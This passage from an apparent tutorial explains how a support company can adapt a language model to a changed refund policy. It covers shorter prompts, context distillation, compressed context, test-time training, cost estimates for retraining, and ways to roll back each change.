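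The company should try a shorter prompt before it pays for training. It could remove outdated entries and move the current policy out of the middle of the prompt. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem from that copy alone. The method needs a second call, but it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of irrelevant text.

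### Context distillation

If a long prompt works well but costs too much, context distillation trains the model to behave as if the prompt were still there. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe a version in which the model learns from its own replies:

1. Make two copies of the model. The teacher gets the long prompt, and the student does not.
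2. Give the student a ticket and let it write a reply.
3. Give the teacher the prompt, the ticket and the student's reply. At each position in the reply, calculate how likely the teacher would have been to write each possible next token.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Repeat with more tickets, then use the student without the prompt.

Training minimises the average, over every position t in the reply, of

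KL( student(next token | x, y before t) ‖ teacher(next token | c, x, y before t) )

where x is the ticket, y is the student's reply and c is the prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that MAUVE uses. Suppose a reply about a toaster returned on day 20 has reached the point where the next word must be "approved" or "refused". The student, which doesn't have the new policy, gives "approved" a probability of 0.90, while the teacher gives it 0.05. The divergence is

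0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.05) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ 2.38

If training lowers the student's probability of "approved" to 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

This method needs tickets but no labelled replies, so it is useful when labels are scarce. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, so if the prompt still contains the 30-day rule, that rule would be trained into the weights. Older versions of context distillation train the student on replies the teacher wrote, so the student gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

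Ye and colleagues tested the method with prompts made of lessons from earlier attempts, up to 16,384 tokens long for mathematics and 8,192 for two puzzle games. They kept the prompts that worked best on separate validation problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives the change in the score on IF-Eval, a general test of following instructions.

| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Distilled, no prompt | IF-Eval |
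|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 31.4 | 38.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 | −0.4 |

The distilled models therefore saved thousands of tokens per call and lost about half a point on general instruction following. They also beat the prompted models, possibly because training gave them practice on up to 6,400 problems or game positions. The game results are less precise, since the 5.5-point advantage on Sokoban is only seven of 128 games. IF-Eval also covers only one kind of forgetting, so the company would still need to test the distilled model on old tickets.

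Restoring the original prompt can also make a distilled model worse. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this lowered accuracy in eight of 14 combinations of model and task. Their remedy adds a second training objective that keeps the model's answers with the prompt close to its answers without it. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the remedy reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt made wrong, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points.

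The company should therefore remove the old prompt everywhere once it switches to a distilled model. It should also check that the model follows a new policy that contradicts the distilled one, because this will happen the next time the refund policy changes. Wang and colleagues' results don't cover this case, since they put back only the original context.

### Compressed context and test-time training

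Context can also be compressed without changing the model's weights. As a model reads a prompt, each layer stores vectors called keys and values for every token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. An ordinary cache saves these vectors to avoid computing them again. Cartridges trains a smaller set of vectors to have much the same effect as the full text. If trained vectors for 800 positions could replace those for 8,000 tokens, each call would process 90% less added context.

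Cartridges' 55% to 58% accuracy in the earlier share-price test could have been luck, so the measured benefit is uncertain. Dorovatas and colleagues warn that aggressive compression can discard critical information, and the share-price test wouldn't show whether an exact number such as "14 days" had survived. Each change to the text also requires new training, so this method suits a long, stable manual better than a refund policy.

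Test-time training instead updates the weights on the inputs that arrive in use. In Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, the method, TLM, needs neither answers nor documents. It trains a LoRA adapter to predict the text of the incoming questions, concentrating on those that the model finds hardest to predict. The reasoning is that a small training step of size η on question x changes the log-probability of the right answer y by about

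η × [gradient of log p(x)] · [gradient of log p(y | x)]

The gradients measure how changing the weights would affect the probabilities of the question and the right answer. If they point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning to predict the question also makes the right answer more likely. Hu and colleagues found a positive or zero dot product in 98.75% of 400 batches of specialist questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

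In reported experiments, TLM improved performance in specialist fields by at least 20% compared with the original models. It requires extra computation while the system is in use and can cause forgetting, though the risk was lower with LoRA than with full training in those experiments. TTARAG, the related method for retrieved passages, took about six times as long per query as plain retrieval.

Training on incoming questions could help the model with the unfamiliar language of thermostat tickets, but it cannot teach the model the new refund window, which the tickets do not state.

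### Choosing and undoing a change

For the support company, these considerations lead to the following procedure:

1. Name the shift: covariate, label or concept. If the cause is unclear, have someone read recent failures and ask what changed in the business.
2. Collect a labelled sample from after the change. Include random tickets to estimate the overall effect and extra tickets of the affected kind, such as late returns. Set some aside for testing before writing any prompt.
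3. Try the cheapest change that supplies what is missing. For a label shift, correct the output probabilities. For a written rule, edit the instructions or replace the document. For an unwritten rule or a matter of style, add recent demonstrations. For an unfamiliar product, retrieve its manual.
4. Run the unchanged and changed systems on the same test tickets. Score new tickets, the affected kind and old tickets with unchanged answers separately, so that a gain on one cannot hide a loss on another.
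5. Estimate what the remaining errors cost. Retrain if removing a realistic share of them is worth more than training, labelling, testing and hosting.

The last step doesn't require a trained model. Suppose the new prompt gets 88% of tickets right, so retraining could add at most 12 points. At fifty tickets a day and $5 per error, even a perfect model would save only $30 a day in errors and $0.40 in tokens. After paying $24 a day for hosting, the company would need 78 days to recover the $500. A more realistic gain of 4 points would save $10 a day, which is less than the cost of hosting, so the company should keep the prompt. At 5,000 tickets a day, the same gain would save $1,000 a day, and a training trial would clearly be worthwhile.

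Starting with the prompt doesn't waste work if the company later decides to train. The prompt protects customers until the trained model is ready, and it can serve as the teacher's context in distillation. By then the company may also have enough labelled tickets for fine-tuning to outperform prompting. The company can also keep using both, as when an agent combines stored experience with GRPO.

Before making any change, the company should save the current version and record how to restore it:

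| Change | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| Corrected probabilities | Go back to the original scores |
| Instructions or demonstrations | Restore the saved prompt |
| Retrieved document | Restore the previous version and its dates in the index |
| Stored experience | Delete the bad record and any notes derived from it, or restore an earlier copy |
| Compressed context | Stop loading the trained vectors |
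| LoRA adapter | Unload the adapter |
| Full fine-tuning or distillation | Return to the saved weights and the prompt that went with them |
| Test-time training | Reset the weights to the copy saved before the updates |

A LoRA adapter is easy to remove while it is separate from the model's weights, but once engineers merge it, they need a copy of the original weights to undo the change. Restoring an old version also removes any good changes made since, so the company should make one change at a time and keep prompts, documents and weights under matching version numbers. It should also record which version produced each reply, because restoring the system doesn't reverse any refunds it has already wrongly refused.
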